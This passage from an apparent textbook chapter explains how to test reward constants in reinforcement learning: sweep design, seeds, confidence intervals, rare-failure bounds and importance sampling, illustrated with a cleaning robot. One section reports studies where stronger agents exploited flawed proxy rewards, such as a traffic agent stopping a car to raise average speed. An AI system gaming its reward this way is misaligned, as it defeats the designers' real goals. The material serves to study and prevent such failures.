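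Larger models can have too many such policies to list. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* presents an algorithm that builds a similar set gradually and gives a bound on the remaining error whenever the user stops it.

### Designing the sweep

When the designer can't find an exact solution, they have to run a sweep. The values should increase by a constant factor, because the difference between 1 and 2 usually matters more than the difference between 101 and 102. Patterson and colleagues describe powers of two as a common choice for the step size of a learning algorithm. For the docking bonus, doubling gives 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24, and the sweep should also include 0 to show what happens without the bonus.

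The designer combines each of the six bonus values with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, so that the sweep can detect joint effects of the bonus and the penalty. With two learning algorithms and ten random seeds each, the sweep has 6 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 360 runs. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so runs with different seeds differ in their initial networks and in the random events during training. If each run takes a lot of computation, the designer can train on a random selection of the combinations.

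Using a second algorithm guards against the kind of overfitting seen in the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, where a reward that worked well with one algorithm often failed with another. The designer should also vary the layout. In a cleaner office, where a sweep collects 6, 5 or 3 grams, the switching values of w + k halve to 4.1 and 6. The best policy in this office with w at 6 and k at 1 is to sit on the dock for the whole shift.

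Even well-spaced test values can miss a policy. In the dusty office, at every tested value of k, docking when clogged is best at w = 6 and staying on the dock is best at w = 12. Docking after every sweep never appears in the results. Patterson and colleagues advise adding values wherever the results change sharply, and here adding w = 7, 8.5 and 10 would reveal the missing policy. They also advise extending the range if the best result lies at one end.

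After choosing a value, the designer should train again with new seeds. The highest of many noisy averages is probably highest partly through luck, as happened with the apparent winners in the Hungry Thirsty reruns. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias and point out that it grows with the number of settings, even if all of them are equally good. Training with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's performance, but it can't show whether the first round picked the right setting.

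### What to record

For each run, the designer should record the goal metric, the number of times each rewarded or penalised event occurs, and how often the agent's actions differ from those of agents trained with other constants. The training return is not enough, because it can stay almost the same when the strategy changes. At w = 6, without discounting, the robot earns 1,040 points per shift by docking when clogged and 1,020 by docking after every sweep. The designer could easily mistake this 2% difference for noise, but the robot makes 40 dock visits with the first strategy and 60 with the second, which is too large a difference to be mistaken for noise.

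To measure disagreement, the designer collects states that the two agents visit, gives each state to both policies and counts how often they choose different actions. The robot's two policies differ only when the filter is dusty. The filter is dusty in a third of the states the first policy visits and half of those the second visits, so the designer should sample from both. Two runs with identical constants may also disagree where the choice of action hardly matters, so their rate of disagreement serves as a baseline.

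Results can also depend on when the agent is measured. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of agents trained with two versions of DQN still fluctuated near the end of training. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, a typical run's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the version and the task. Averaging returns over several late checkpoints reduces this noise. The number of test cases also matters. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500.

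### How many seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent text, calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. With n runs, an average score of X̄ and a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true average is

X̄ ± t · s/√n

where t is about 4.3 for three runs and 2.3 for ten. This formula works well if the scores follow a bell curve, which they often don't. The alternative is a bootstrap interval. A program draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

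Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks, was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper reports little benefit from using more than five runs on most tasks. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few.

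For testing a bonus, the second view is safer, because a narrow interval can be wrong. On two of the tasks in *CRAX*, three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of runs did extremely badly, so there was a 60% chance that a set of ten runs would include none of them. At that failure rate, a designer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

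For the same reason, the designer shouldn't discard extreme runs. The interquartile mean, a popular summary, drops the best and worst quarters of the scores. This is useful for averaging over many games when some are trivial and others nearly impossible. But Patterson and colleagues saw a few DQN agents learn to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode, and an interquartile mean would exclude their scores. Patterson and colleagues suggest instead using a tolerance interval, a range that probably contains a stated share of all agents. With 46 runs, for example, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of agents would score between the worst and best scores observed.

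To test only whether two average scores differ, a rough rule is to use 16 × (s/d)² runs per setting, where s is the standard deviation of scores across runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a true difference of size d. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per setting, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes 100. Using the same seeds for every setting and comparing runs with the same seed can reduce these numbers, if seeds that give high scores under one setting tend to give high scores under the other. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* pairs 50 seeds in this way.

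A sweep also involves many comparisons. Among 20 pairs of settings with no real difference, an average of one will look significant at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

### One number for sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to summarise a sweep over several environments. They rescale the scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Then they calculate

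sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each environment − average score with the best single setting for all of them

Suppose that with a bonus of 1.5, the cleaning robot scores 0.9 in the dusty office and 1.0 in the clean one, and that with a bonus of 6, it scores 1.0 in the dusty office and 0 in the clean one. Choosing the better bonus for each office gives an average of 1.0. The best single bonus, 1.5, averages 0.95, so the sensitivity is 0.05 and the designer can use 1.5 in both offices with little loss in score.

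Adkins and colleagues also count how many settings a user has to tune for each environment to reach 95% of the best average score. They developed both measures for the settings of learning algorithms and score agents by return. In a sweep over reward constants, the designer has to use the goal metric instead, because the return changes with the constants.

One study tested PPO and six variants with 625 combinations of settings on five simulated bodies. It ran each algorithm 200 times for every combination and body, about 4.4 million runs in total. The three variants that rescaled the advantages PPO uses to update the policy reached higher scores when tuned, but also depended more on tuning. A designer who changes how the algorithm normalises advantages should therefore repeat the test of the bonus.

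### Events too rare to appear in the sweep

If the cleaning robot never falls down the stairs during the sweep, that shows only that falls are fairly rare. If the robot falls with probability p per shift, the chance of n shifts without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To show that the robot falls less than once in 10,000 shifts, the designer needs about 30,000 shifts without a fall. If one fall occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the test needs about 47,000 shifts in total. Discarding the fall and restarting the count would make the bound invalid.

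Checking whether the fall penalty affects the best policy takes far fewer shifts. The robot sweeps 80 times per shift if it docks when clogged and 60 times if it docks after every sweep, so docking when clogged gives it 20 more chances to fall. That policy is ahead by 20 points per shift, and with a penalty of 500 it loses its lead only if the robot falls more than once per 500 sweeps on average. About 1,500 sweeps without a fall, or 19 shifts, are enough to rule that out.

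These bounds apply to one trained policy under the test conditions. They don't show how often another training run would produce a robot that falls. For that estimate, each training run counts as one trial. If none of 50 runs produces such a robot, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6% on the share of runs that would. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives 7.1% for zero events in 50 runs because it uses the two-sided Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious.

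Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed. The designer makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for the change by weighting each episode by its probability in normal conditions divided by its probability in the altered simulator.

Suppose the robot's stair sensor fails in one shift in 1,000, and the robot falls in 5% of those shifts. The true rate is one fall in 20,000 shifts, so seeing 50 falls would take about a million ordinary shifts. If the designer makes the sensor fail in half of the simulated shifts, 2,000 shifts will contain about 50 falls. Each fall gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/2,000, or one in 20,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, the same as with a million ordinary shifts.

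The saving is just as large when no falls occur. If sensor failure is the only cause of falls, 30 shifts with a failed sensor and no fall limit the chance of falling in such a shift to at most 10%. Multiplying that by 1/1,000 gives an upper bound of one in 10,000, which meets the target.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the designer knows what causes falls. A wet floor might also make the robot fall, but the altered simulator doesn't make wet floors more common. About 1,000 of the 2,000 simulated shifts have a working sensor. Even if none of these ends in a fall, the bound on falls from other causes is still 3 in 1,000. Methods that search automatically for ways to fail, such as those of Corso and colleagues, reduce the risk of missing a cause, but they can search only among the events that the simulator contains.

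### Repeating the test with stronger training

A bonus value that works for a weak learner can fail for a stronger one. At w = 8, docking after every sweep earns only 1.5% more discounted reward than docking when clogged. A short training run might produce a policy that docks when clogged and collects 880 grams, which would make a bonus of 8 look safe. A longer run is more likely to find the higher-reward policy, which docks after every sweep and collects 720 grams.

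The main early study of this problem is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward.

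| Kind of flaw | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, applied to only part of the task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was a short average journey time. Small networks learned to merge their car onto a motorway, delaying the others only slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving fast, but the stopped car never arrived.

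Wrong bonus constants belong in the first row of the table, where only one proxy in four caused harm, by setting the penalty for changing lanes too low. That share is a very rough guide because there were only four such proxies, and it may understate the risk because it covers only changes in network size. For Riverraid, Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, using a proxy that set the penalty for jerky movement too low. This proxy counts as harmless in the table, but the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

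In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even where the true reward later fell. A high correlation early in training is therefore no reason to skip the test with stronger agents.

Later studies found the same pattern with training time and data. Verma's search agent became less accurate while its training score rose, and the shaped reward in the CARLA driving experiments failed with larger mini-batches. A designer should therefore vary at least the network size and the length of training, and keep checkpoints from the whole run to detect a late fall in the goal metric.

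Pan and colleagues also tested whether bad policies can be detected without measuring the true reward, by comparing each new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. The best detector for each task gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one 71% to 89% of the time. But no single detector was the best on every task, and one did slightly worse than chance on the pandemic task. A difference in actions shows that the strategy has changed, but the goal metric is still needed to show whether the change is for the worse.

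### Reading the results

A result is stable if the goal metric, the event counts and the agents' actions barely change when the constant doubles or halves. If this holds for both algorithms, for the different layouts and for stronger training, the exact value matters little within that range. The event counts also show whether the event that triggers the bonus or penalty occurred in training. If the robot never falls in training, the fall penalty is never applied, so changing it from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference and the sweep doesn't test it.

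In a graded result, the average goal metric changes gradually with the constant, but the designer should look at the individual runs before concluding that behaviour does too. An average of 800 grams at w = 7 could come from robots that all collect about 800, or from equal numbers that collect 880 and 720. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on the car in the valley and found an average final return of about −425. Most agents scored around −450 and a minority around −250, so the average described hardly any of them.

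If the runs fall into two groups, the constant is probably near a switching value, or one group has failed to learn. If every run shifts a little, the task may contain many small decisions with different switching values, or the algorithm may be adding randomness to its choices. The designer can then choose the constant by comparing how much each value lowers the goal metric.

When behavior changes abruptly with the bonus, the designer should first test more bonus values around the jump, then score the policies from both sides of it under both rewards, as in the coin game. If the robot never docks after training at w = 0, it has failed to learn the better policy, because docking when clogged earns more even without the bonus. Longer training, a different algorithm, or a small bonus may fix that.

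The policies for w = 6 and w = 12 each earn more than the other under their own reward, so the best policy changes between those values. More training would make the problem worse. The designer can set the bonus well below the jump, and 1.5 leaves a wide margin in both offices. Alternatively, the designer can make the bonus potential-based by penalizing the robot for each stage of dirt that the dock later rewards it for removing. Repeated visits with a clean filter would then gain it nothing, and the jump would disappear.
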